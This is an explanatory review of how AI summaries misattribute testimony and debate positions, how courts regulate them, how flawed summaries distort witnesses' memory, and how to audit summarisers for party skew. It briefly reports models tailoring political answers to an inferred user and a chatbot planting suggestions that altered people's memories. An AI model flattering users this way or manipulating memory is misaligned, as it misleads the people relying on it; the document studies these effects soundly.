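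The prototype uses nine public depositions from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines, or roughly 150 pages at the usual 25 lines a page. Farzi and colleagues give no error rates and no results from lawyers using the prototype. Page and line numbers should make attribution easier to check, because a lawyer can see at once whether the cited line is a question or an answer. But the extracted facts could contain the same mistake as the summary. If the model lists "Mr Pell knew the brakes were worn" as a fact, a summary that repeats it will pass the software's check. Each fact would need a label showing who asserted it and whether the witness agreed.

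The closest evidence on attribution in legal material is still the TikTok study by Hagar and colleagues, which mixed legal documents with news articles. A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could collect cross-examination questions whose premises the witness denied or ignored, have several models summarise the transcripts, and count how many of those premises appeared as testimony in the summaries.

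### What courts allow

Courts' rules on AI mostly cover what lawyers file, especially invented case citations, which are a different error from misattribution. Rules for the courts' own staff are rarer. In *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026), 21 of Canada's 51 courts answered questions about generative AI. Only three said they had rules for how law clerks could use it. Eleven said the guidelines of the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, shaped their judges' approach.

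Felsky and Eltis (2024) wrote the first edition of the council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*. Their central rule is that judges may not delegate decisions to anyone else, including a law clerk or a computer program. They mention AI summaries once, in a warning about who can access automatic transcripts and summaries of confidential video meetings. They also ask judges to verify AI output as far as possible, but don't explain how to verify a summary of testimony. The council released updated guidelines in October 2026, as Salyzyn (2026) notes in *Summarize This?*, and several Quebec courts had published their own the month before.

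The ban on delegation also matters for summaries, because a judge sitting without a jury has to work out what each witness said before deciding whom to believe. A judge who relied on a summary containing Mr Pell's "admission" would in effect have delegated the decision on a disputed fact to the software.

Individual courts in Canada have taken different approaches to AI. The British Columbia Court of Appeal told Mach that its technology committee was considering AI for transcription and summarising. Its law clerks can already use the AI summaries of past cases on CanLII, a free legal database, to see quickly whether a case is relevant, but they can't cite those summaries directly. A similar rule would be good for testimony, with readers using the summary to find a passage and then citing the transcript. The province's Supreme Court, which holds trials, is piloting rough, uncertified automatic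 transcripts for lawyers. Anyone who summarises these transcripts should check the speaker labels first.

Quebec's Court of Appeal is more restrictive. Several of its justices tried AI legal software for a few weeks, and the results worried the court enough that it temporarily barred judges, clerks and other staff from using such tools. The Superior Court of Quebec instead ran a pilot with 22 volunteer judges from December 2025 to March 2026. They could not use AI to draft rulings or for any part of a decision. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions, which is encouraging but probably an undercount, since judges can't report errors they don't notice. The judges also used the tools mainly to revise text, translate and draft, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate on testimony.

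Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal has permanently adopted AI summaries of its cases. During the pilot, the court published a summary only after the judge who chaired the panel had approved it. This works well for a court's own decisions because the chair knows what the panel decided and can compare the summary with a written text, but checking a summary of a week of testimony would take far longer.

### AI summaries and witnesses' memories

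A faulty summary can affect a witness's testimony if the witness reads it before testifying. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how such summaries affect people's memory of an event they have watched. The 331 participants saw an animated video in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One to two days later, each participant read a summary that either matched the video or contained misleading details, including the wrong sign. They then took a memory test with two choices per question.

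Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. It made no difference whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written the summary, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Participants who were familiar with AI or distrusted it were no less likely to be misled.

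According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers planted the wrong details by editing AI-written summaries so that people who had seen one sign read about the other. In a separate test of the models' own mistakes, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 20 summaries of the two videos. Every summary had at least seven mistakes, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two short animations and one prompt are too few to establish a general error rate, and summarising a video is a different task from summarising a transcript.

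The two percentages also don't prove that the summaries changed anyone's memory. Some participants may never have noticed the sign and believed what they read. Suppose 28% remembered the sign and ignored the summary, while the rest had no memory of it and followed the summary 77% of the time. The two groups would then score about 83% and 45%, almost exactly their actual scores. Psychologists have argued over this ambiguity since Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues ran a similar experiment with stop and yield signs in 1978. The practical result for a court is much the same, because either way a witness sincerely describes the wrong sign.

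Other experiments have had similar results. MIT Media Lab's *AI Doesn't Just Lie* describes one in which a chatbot altered people's accounts of a filmed robbery by putting suggestions into its questions, as a cross-examiner might. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors or watching body-camera footage reduced these effects. The journal abstract describes these safeguards as largely effective, but the same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident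 Report?* (2026), reports only "partial protection".

Witnesses should therefore write down their own account before reading anyone's summary of the event, and check any later summary against a recording if there is one. The risk is greater when two witnesses read the same faulty summary, because they may agree on the same false detail and appear to corroborate each other. Courts often keep witnesses out of the room while others testify so that their accounts stay independent, and sending a later witness an AI summary of the day's testimony would defeat that purpose.

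The experiments don't show that AI summaries distort memory more than human ones do, and neither Sim and colleagues nor Spearing and colleagues tested whether people misremember who said what at a hearing. An experiment to test that would have people watch a hearing, read a summary that swaps two speakers' positions, and then match speakers to positions. Until someone runs it, a clerk who attended a hearing and is correcting an AI draft should work from the transcript or the recording, since reading the draft may already have changed what the clerk remembers.

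## Designing a test for party skew

Party skew is the part of the difference in attribution precision or recall between parties that other features of the speeches do not explain. Speaking order, for example, can cause more errors for one side of a trial or debate even when the model favours neither. To measure party skew, an auditor has to define equal treatment, rule out other explanations and check enough claims to distinguish a real gap from chance.

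### Standards of fairness

An auditor could reasonably hold a summary to any of three standards. Equal precision means that the summary's attributions to each party are equally likely to be right. Equal recall means that the summary reports the same share of each party's main positions. Proportional coverage means that each party's share of the summary matches its share of the speaking time.

These standards can conflict. Suppose Coast Party members speak for 80 minutes at a hearing and Plains Party members for 40, and each party presents 10 main positions. Three summaries of the hearing each contain 12 attributed claims, and every correct claim covers a different position.

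| Summary | Coast claims | Plains claims | Precision (Coast, Plains) | Recall (Coast, Plains) | Ratio of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, all correct | 4, all correct | 100%, 100% | 80%, 40% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 6, all correct | 6, all correct | 100%, 100% | 60%, 60% | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 8, of which 4 correct | 4, all correct | 50%, 100% | 40%, 40% | 2 to 1 |

Summary 1 fails on recall, summary 2 on proportional coverage and summary 3 on precision. A useful summary of this hearing could meet all three standards only by repeating itself, for example by reporting four of the Coast Party's positions twice each.

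Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, faced a similar choice when they tested summaries for gender bias. They required that people who are equally prominent in the source be equally likely to appear in the summary. They decided against requiring equal space for every group, because a summariser would then have to counteract any imbalance in the source, which is hard to reconcile with reporting it faithfully. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, scored news summaries on five separate measures, including equal space and space in proportion to the source, and different model families led on different measures. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a system as the fairest by citing only a measure on which it leads.

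In summaries of proceedings, a party can demand at least equal precision, since a false claim about a member does harm however long the member spoke. Equal recall is the best test of whether a summary represents both sides, although it depends on a list of main positions that partisans may dispute. Speaking time is easy to measure, but using it as the standard rewards long-windedness, and it also depends on the chair and the rules. An auditor can therefore test precision and recall and report the shares of speaking time beside them. The auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results, so that no one can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

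### Explanations other than party

In a US House committee, a majority member normally questions the witness first, then a minority member, and the two sides alternate by seniority. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* lists many exceptions. Some chairs may call two majority members for each minority member, to reflect the numbers present. Some committees exempt the chair and the senior minority member from the five-minute limit on questions. Party, seniority, speaking order and length are therefore already correlated in the transcript that a model summarizes.

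Some committees have an "early bird" rule: members who arrive after the hearing starts speak in order of arrival, so a senior member who comes late also speaks late. Including these committees in the sample makes it easier for an auditor to separate the effects of seniority from those of speaking order.

In a multilingual parliament, one party's members may mostly speak a language that the model handles less well. Cunningham and colleagues examined the effect of language by summarising each European Parliament debate twice, once from the original speeches and once from the official English translation. But when they compared parties, they adjusted only for speaking order, so differences in language, length or topic could explain some of the gaps they found.

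Topic matters because parties choose what to talk about. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) tested how well seven models identify the stance of political statements. Accuracy varied mainly between datasets and was lower when the target of a statement was ambiguous. If one party spends a hearing on a specific clause and the other on the general direction of policy, the second party's positions may be harder to report.

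A simulation by Steen and Markert shows that topic can badly mislead an auditor. In their news articles, men appeared more often in stories about sport and women in stories about family. Their crude summarisers included one that picked three sentences at random and one designed to be sexist, which favoured sentences about men in sports stories and about women in family stories. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a measure of departure from equal mentions of men and women gave the random summariser a bias score of 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02, where 0 means no bias.

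Adjusting for the balance of men and women in the source changed the scores to 0.02 and 0.10, which is the right order. But a third summariser, which ignored gender and took more sentences from sports stories, still scored 0.14. Similarly, a system that goes into more detail about the economy than about housing would seem to favour whichever party talks more about the economy.

### Correcting for speaking order

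Suppose a model gets 2% of claims wrong when they come from early speeches and 8% when they come from the middle of a debate, whichever party is speaking. Party A's members mostly speak in the middle, and Party B's mostly speak early.

| | Early claims | Errors | Middle claims | Errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 100 | 2 | 300 | 24 | 26 of 400, or 6.5% |
| Party B | 300 | 6 | 100 | 8 | 14 of 400, or 3.5% |

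Party A's error rate is nearly twice Party B's, although the model's error rate is the same for both parties at each position. With 400 claims per party, the gap falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A sample of 4,000 per party would make the gap highly significant, but speaking order would still explain all of it.

A regression estimates how much each feature contributes to the error rate while holding the others constant. Its simplest form here is:

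> error rate = 2% + (6 points × middle) + (0 points × Party A)

"Middle" is 1 for a claim from a middle speech and 0 for a claim from an early one. "Party A" is 1 for a claim from a Party A speech and 0 otherwise. The equation fits all four groups exactly, with no effect of party. Now suppose the model's error rate were 2 points higher for Party A at each position, or 4% and 10%. Party A's overall error rate would be 8.5%, and the raw gap between the parties would be 5 points. In the regression, 2 of those points would be due to party and 3 to speaking order.

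Auditors normally use a logistic regression, which keeps every predicted error rate between 0% and 100%. If p is the probability that a claim is wrong, a fuller model might be:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × order + b₂ × order² + b₃ × length + b₄ × language + b₅ × seniority + b₆ × topic + b₇ × party

The squared term lets the regression capture errors that peak in the middle of a debate and fall towards the end. Cunningham and colleagues used the same two order terms in their regression predicting each speaker's BERTScore. In the example with Parties A and B, a logistic regression estimates that the odds of an error are about 4.3 times as high for middle speeches and again shows no effect of party.

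The data should have one row per attributed claim when testing precision and one row per main position when testing recall. In the recall test, the regression predicts whether the summary left the position out or got it wrong. Language and topic are categories, so each usually needs several coefficients. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per coefficient, so the 40 errors in the example would support only about four coefficients.

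Before fitting a regression, the auditor should tabulate party against each of the other features. If every Party A speech came in the middle and every Party B speech came early, no regression could separate the effect of party from the effect of order. Ministers present the same problem in many parliaments, because they all belong to the governing side. The auditor can include ministers from both parties by using hearings from before and after a change of government.

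An auditor can fairly adjust for the length of a member's speech, but adjusting for the length of the summary's passage about that member can hide a skew, because giving one party less room may be how the model disadvantages it. Averaging over all speaking positions can also hide a skew that occurs only in the middle of debates, so a large enough study should estimate the party gap separately for early, middle and late speeches. If a summariser omits nearly every speaker, there is little room for a difference between parties to appear. Cunningham and colleagues could detect a party gap in one model only after a change of method made it omit fewer speakers.

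The published results should still include the raw gap. The running order causes it, but Party A's supporters are still reading summaries with nearly twice the error rate. The adjusted figure shows the developer what to fix.

### The label-swap test

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. The label-swap test avoids this limitation by having the model summarise the same transcript twice, with the party labels or names exchanged the second time. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference in errors must come from the labels.

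In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) used an early version of this design on news. They collected 157,648 articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's throughout, and in further versions with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. They ran the original and altered articles through four summarisers from before GPT-3, one of which copied sentences from the article while the others wrote their own. They then compared how often certain names and words appeared in each pair of summaries, allowing for length.

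The three summarisers that wrote their own sentences tended to mention Trump less often than they mentioned another president in the same article. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" with his name. Most of the models linked Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

Zhou and Tan rightly do not interpret these results as bias against Trump or conservatives. Replacing Trump with Bush, a fellow Republican, also increased the mentions, so the effect seems to concern Trump himself more than his party. The "Vice President" result probably reflects old training data, because the three models that wrote their own sentences had been fine-tuned on news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time. With so many articles, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the paper's main tables give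 the direction and significance of the differences but not their size. The researchers also didn't check the summaries for accuracy, so a difference is not necessarily an error.

Exchanging names can also make an article false. Articles about impeachment were among those whose summaries changed most when Biden replaced Trump, perhaps partly because Biden had not been impeached. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and had models judge whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person. They first excluded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, such as one containing "US President Donald Trump", and wrote a male and a female version of the rest. As a control, they gave each politician an invented counterpart of the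 same gender, age and country. A model can know nothing about an invented person, so the comparison helps show how much the model's judgments depend on a politician's reputation.

For a set of hearings, the test could go as follows.

1. Choose hearings at which both parties speak. Make a second version of each transcript with the party labels exchanged.
2. Give the members invented names in both versions, and remove other clues such as constituencies and past offices. Drop any passage that the exchange would make false.
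3. Summarise both versions with the same model, settings and prompt, several times each.
4. Replace the names and parties in the finished summaries with neutral codes such as "Speaker 4" before anyone grades them.
5. Match the claims across the two versions, and count those that are right under one label and wrong under the other.

The prompt must stay the same because models also respond to what they infer about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) studied six models and found that telling a model the user was a conservative Republican moved its answers on one set of questions to the right by 28 to 62 percentage points. A cue that the user was a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. If a system's standing instructions name a particular member's office, an audit should keep those instructions because the result could differ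 without them.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose the two sets of summaries have 1,000 claims in common.

| | Right with the Coast label | Wrong with the Coast label |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the Plains label | 915 | 15 |
| Wrong with the Plains label | 30 | 40 |

The error rate is 7% when the speaker has the Plains label and 5.5% when the same speaker has the Coast label. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, excludes the 955 claims on which the label made no difference. If labels didn't matter, the other 45 should split about evenly between errors that occur only with the Plains label and errors that occur only with the Coast label.

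> McNemar statistic = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 40 tests.

This calculation assumes that the 45 claims are independent. If 12 of the 30 came from one hearing in which the model confused two members, the evidence would be much weaker. It is safer to calculate the difference between the labels for each hearing, then randomly swap the labels of whole hearings thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a total difference at least as large as the observed one.

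A model can also write two different summaries of the same text, so the auditor should compare repeated summaries of the unaltered transcript. If about 45 claims change there too, chance explains most of the changes between labels, although chance alone should not favour either label. Repeated runs also show how many claims appear in only one version, which the paired count leaves out. The list of main positions avoids this problem because every position on it gets a verdict under both labels.

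Each claim's original speaker also matters. Suppose that 28 of the 30 errors under the Plains label came from Coast members' speeches, and 13 of the 15 under the Coast label came from Plains members' speeches. Then 41 of the 45 errors occurred when the label did not match the speaker's party, and the mismatch probably caused them. The split of 30 to 15 could simply mean that Coast members had made more of the claims. Using equal numbers of claims from each party rules out that explanation.

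### What exchanging labels cannot detect

Models recognise well-known politicians, so if a transcript calls Nancy Pelosi a Republican, the model may ignore the label and rely on what it learned about her in training. Invented names help, but the positions in a speech can still reveal the speaker's party. A model that treats a speech according to the party it infers will make the same errors under either label, and the test will miss the skew. An auditor can check for this by removing all the labels, asking the model to guess each speaker's party, and separately analysing the speeches whose party it can't identify, since the test is most informative for those.

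A model may also be worse at condensing one side's arguments, whoever makes them. Swapping party labels doesn't change the arguments, so it can't detect this skew. A regression can, but only if the auditor has measured everything else that makes those arguments harder to summarise. If a regression on the original transcripts finds a gap and the label-swap test does not, the cause could be the content of the speeches or some unmeasured feature. Comparing speeches for and against the same bill, matched for length and position in the transcript, would narrow down the cause.

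### Hiding the party from the grader

A grader's reaction to a party can be mistaken for a skew in the summaries. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested for such reactions with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models labelled every statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration, once without a party name and once under each of four party names. The name of the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 percentage points more likely, and the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely. The models still relied on the party names when told not to.

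The statements came from an experiment with human coders, published in 2018. Naming the Greens or the Freedom Party also shifted the coders' labels, but naming either of the two centrist parties did not. All four party names shifted the models' labels. According to the University of Zurich, Germani and Spitale found a related bias in which models evaluate a text differently depending on its stated source.

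A small difference in how strictly a judge model treats the parties can create a false finding of skew. Suppose that 4% of the claims about each party are wrong and the judge catches 90% of those errors. If it wrongly flags 2% of the correct claims about the Coast Party but 5% of those about the Plains Party, it will report error rates of 5.5% and 8.4%. Replacing party names with neutral codes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the judge may still infer the party from the content. The auditor should measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately for each party, using claims that people have checked.

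Human graders need the same precautions. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that annotators' labels differed significantly by political identity, both for images from the United States and for text from the Netherlands. Two graders with opposing politics should judge each claim independently, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed.

### How many claims to check

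Small differences between low error rates take a lot of data to detect. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a gap of the given size if it exists. To tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6% at the 5% significance level, the number of claims needed for each party is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula treats claims as independent, but claims from the same hearing tend to be right or wrong together because they share a transcript, a topic and a set of speakers. With 20 claims per party from each hearing and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number of claims needed rises by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 3,600 per party, which takes about 180 hearings.

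| Error rates to tell apart | Claims per party if independent | Claims per party with 20 per hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 | 1,070 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 | 3,600 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,740 | 13,100 |

The larger figures may be higher than necessary if both parties speak at every hearing, because a bad recording then harms both and its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. Adjusting for other features increases the number needed. In the example with Parties A and B, the overlap between party and speaking order raises it by about a third.

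Few existing datasets are big enough. If ChatGPT's opinions in the Brazilian study had divided evenly between two parties, each side would have about ten per hearing and only about 2,100 in total. By the same formula, telling a 4% rate from a 6% rate would take about 2,700 per side.

The label-swap test needs fewer claims than a comparison of separate speeches because each speech serves as its own control. To detect a difference between rates like the 7% and 5.5% in the McNemar example with 80% power, the label-swap test would need about 1,500 claims, each checked under both labels. Comparing separate speeches would require about 4,100 claims per party. Both figures assume that claims are independent. The example had only 1,000 claims, so it would have missed a real effect of that size about two times in five.

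### Many comparisons and many parties

An auditor who tests five models on precision and recall in two chambers runs 20 tests. Even if no model is skewed, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. The McNemar result of 5.0 would not be significant after this correction even if it were one of only three tests. It is better to name one main comparison before collecting any data and treat the others as leads to test on new hearings.

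The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of parties. The seven groups in the European Parliament study by Cunningham and colleagues form 21 pairs. An auditor can begin with one test of whether adding party to the regression improves it, and compare individual parties only if it does. Cunningham and colleagues used the largest group as the baseline, but comparing each party with the average of all parties is easier to read because no party serves as the norm.

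Steen and Markert offer a single score for any number of groups. For each group, they calculate the odds that a summary mentions a person, which is the probability of a mention divided by the probability of no mention. They then divide the highest odds by the lowest and subtract 1. If a summary mentions 60% of one party's speakers and 50% of another's, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the score is 0.5. Equal odds give a score of 0, but with seven parties the highest and lowest odds will differ somewhat by chance, so the auditor should compare the score with those from many random reshufflings of the speakers' parties.

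Label-swap tests also work with several parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers could show every statement under every label because each statement stood alone. A debate among seven parties has 5,040 arrangements of the labels, but seven are enough if all the labels shift by one party each time, because every speech then appears once under each label.

A party with two members may make only a few dozen claims in a year, so its error rate is too uncertain to test alone. The auditor can pool several years or combine parties into government and opposition. Grouping parties this way can hide a skew, because the opposition may include parties to the left and right of the government, and errors against one can offset errors in favour of the other.

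## What studies have found about party skew

Only one published study appears to have compared how well AI summaries of a real legislature's debates report what members of different parties said. That study, by Cunningham and colleagues, found that summaries of European Parliament debates reported left-of-centre members more fully than others. The rest of the evidence comes from news summaries and chatbots' answers to political questions, and little of it tests whether a summary attributes statements to the right person.

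### The European Parliament study

The researchers took 1,242 speeches from 50 plenary debates held in 2005 and 2006. The 708 speakers belonged to seven party groups, which are alliances of national parties with similar views. The debates are old because the researchers needed each speech in both its original language and an official English translation, which the Parliament stopped providing after that term.

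Five models summarised the debates: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model used four methods. Two summarise the whole debate in one pass, and the other two are hierarchical, condensing each speech before combining the results. With two versions of every transcript, this made 50 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 2,000 summaries. A sixth model, Qwen3, then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary, and BERTScore compared the reconstruction with the original speech.

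Speaking order had a strong effect. The table shows the scores the study's regression predicts for plain one-pass summaries, calculated from its published coefficients.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

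Both Claude models favoured early speakers. Sonnet 4's score for a speaker in the middle was less than two-fifths of its score for the first speaker. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle altogether. Cunningham and colleagues call GPT-5 the exception to this bias in one passage but list it among the strongly biased models in another. Its coefficients suggest something in between. Its scores showed a modest, statistically significant decline over the debate, but the dip in the middle was not significant.

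Language mattered less than speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language to estimate roughly how much of that language the models had seen in training. As expected, speakers of languages with fewer articles scored lower. But the gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, which should have removed it. The researchers suggest that the translations were already missing some information, because the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language.

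The scoring method may also explain the gap. In both conditions, the software compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language. An English account of a Hungarian speech might therefore score lower than an equally good account of an English one. Comparing the reconstructions with the English translations instead would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring method.

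After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found higher scores for left-of-centre groups in summaries by both Claude models. Phi-4 had a similar gap, but only with the hierarchical methods, which omitted fewer speakers. The researchers describe no such gap for GPT-5 or Gemma 3, so their abstract overstates the result by reporting party differences "across all models". They plot the party estimates but give no figures in the text, so it is hard to say how much a typical right-of-centre member lost.

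The gap was mainly in recall. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said, but there was no clear sign that more false statements were attributed to right-of-centre members. In the invented hearing on speed limiters, a summary with this skew might correctly report all of Ms Bram's arguments and only one of Mr Teale's. The precision results are less certain, because speakers omitted from a summary were given a precision of 1, which could have hidden more frequent misreporting of right-of-centre members.

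### Doubts about the party result

The regression adjusted only for speaking order, so a group whose members made longer speeches would have lower recall even if the summaries gave every member equal space. The content of the speeches could have a similar effect. Qwen3 sorted each reconstruction into issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and a speech that mocks a proposal or objects to the procedure contains less that fits those categories than one that makes a detailed proposal. A group with fewer English speakers would also tend to score lower.

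The estimates may also look more certain than they are. Each model summarised every debate eight times, so each speech appears in the data repeatedly, and many members spoke more than once. The published regression formula has no term for the debate or the speaker. Unless the researchers accounted for this repetition another way, they treated repeated measurements of one speech as independent evidence.

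The age of the debates is a further limitation. Developers have long used Europarl, a collection of the Parliament's transcripts, to train language software, so the models may have already seen some of these speeches. The groups to the right of the centre-right European People's Party have also grown much larger since these debates, and models might treat their members differently.

However, the gap had the same direction in models from two developers and matches earlier work on social media. Nannan Huang, Haytham Fayek and Xiuzhen Zhang (2024) found in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* that older models such as GPT-2 and BART favoured left-of-centre positions when summarising posts. The European Parliament study is therefore reasonable evidence that these two Claude models reported left-of-centre members more fully, but weak evidence that party was the reason.

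There appears to be no replication and no comparable study of the US Congress or the British Parliament. The data and code are public, so anyone could rerun the analysis with newer models, add speech length and language, and replace BERTScore with a claim-by-claim check. The C-QUERI dataset of committee hearings could supply transcripts for a study of Congress.

The most closely related study is *Machine Minds and Political Divides*, a conference paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague (Greene, Cross and Greene). It estimates each party's political position twice, once from its original speeches in the European Parliament and once from AI summaries of them. Comparing the two estimates could reveal a skew that recall might miss, such as summaries that mention every party but make one sound more moderate than it was. The published abstract gives no figures.

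### News summaries

News studies are larger and more recent, but they disagree about the direction of any lean. Huang and colleagues built FairNews, a dataset of 742 articles about 181 events. At least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet covered each event. They tested 13 open models from three families (Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5). In one experiment, each model summarised equal numbers of articles from the left, centre and right, and the researchers measured the summaries' political leaning. A balanced set would be about a third left, a third centre and a third right. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

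| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content. Huang and colleagues describe the Qwen family as the most left-leaning, but only its smallest model leaned clearly left, and its three largest leaned slightly or clearly right. These results do not support the idea that language models generally favour the left when they summarise.

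All 13 models also seemed to neglect the centre. In contrast, *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries clustered around the centre, with Grok 4's varying the most. Nine models summarised news under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning, and one fixed evaluator scored all the results. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. But both also relied on automatic scoring, and a scorer that labels text as centrist too rarely or too readily could produce either result. Running both scorers on the same summaries would show whether the scoring accounts for the difference.

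FairNews also labels each article by its outlet's leaning, so a plain factual report from a right-leaning newspaper counts as right-leaning. Its creators acknowledge this limitation. The study also found that the order of the articles made no significant difference, unlike the order of speeches in the European Parliament. This may be because there was less to read, as no event had more than nine articles or 5,000 words in total.

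In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) tested whether summaries of political news lean left or right. For each of 1,018 political events, they asked four models for a neutral summary of a centrist outlet's report, then used embeddings to compare it with articles about the same event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries were slightly to the right of GPT-4o mini's, by 0.005 on a scale where 1 means identical. The difference is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a standard deviation, which a reader would be unlikely to notice.

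Even that small difference shows only how the models compare with one another. The centrist reports may have been closer to one side, and the paper gives no figures for them. Zhang and colleagues also contradict themselves. They observe that the summaries most similar to both sides' articles, which they consider the best, tend to be closer to the right, but then conclude that the best summaries lean left.

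The largest of these studies, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), tested the AI features in three products people already use, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The study used 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets, collected in February and March 2026. According to a judge model, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

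Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. In Edge, it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets, 88.4% for centrist ones and 88.0% for right-leaning ones. The differences were not significant in Edge or the other browsers. This is good evidence that a summariser can be about equally accurate for both sides, but the judge checked sentences against news articles and did not separately check who had said what.

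The summaries did tone down some political stances more than others.

| Stance of the article | Number of articles | Summaries with a more neutral stance |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Against Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| For Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Against Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

In a summary of a hearing, the same tendency would weaken the Republicans' defence of their own record while keeping more of their opponents' criticism. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pattern may simply reflect differences in how the articles expressed their stances.

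Labelling errors could also explain much of it. About 8,700 articles were neutral towards Republicans. Suppose the judge model wrongly labelled 2% of these as favourable and another 2% as hostile, or about 175 articles each way. The mislabelled articles would make up a fifth of the favourable group but only 4% of the much larger hostile group. If the judge then correctly labelled their summaries as neutral, it would look as if the browser had toned them down. Errors on this scale are plausible, since people checked a small sample of the judge's labels for stance towards Republicans and found that only 82% were right.

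This explanation fits Edge's treatment of ideology less well. Edge made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral but 34% of left-leaning ones, although the two groups were similar in size. Chrome and Comet showed no such difference on the same articles. This suggests the cause is in Edge's model or instructions, though Edge could be responding to the articles' style rather than their politics.

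### Political lean in chatbots' answers

Far more research has examined how models answer questions about politics. In May 2026, the company Forum AI published NewsBench, which evaluated 12,542 answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs. Experts from both US parties, including former officials, economists and journalists, defined the standards. Forum AI tuned judge models until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

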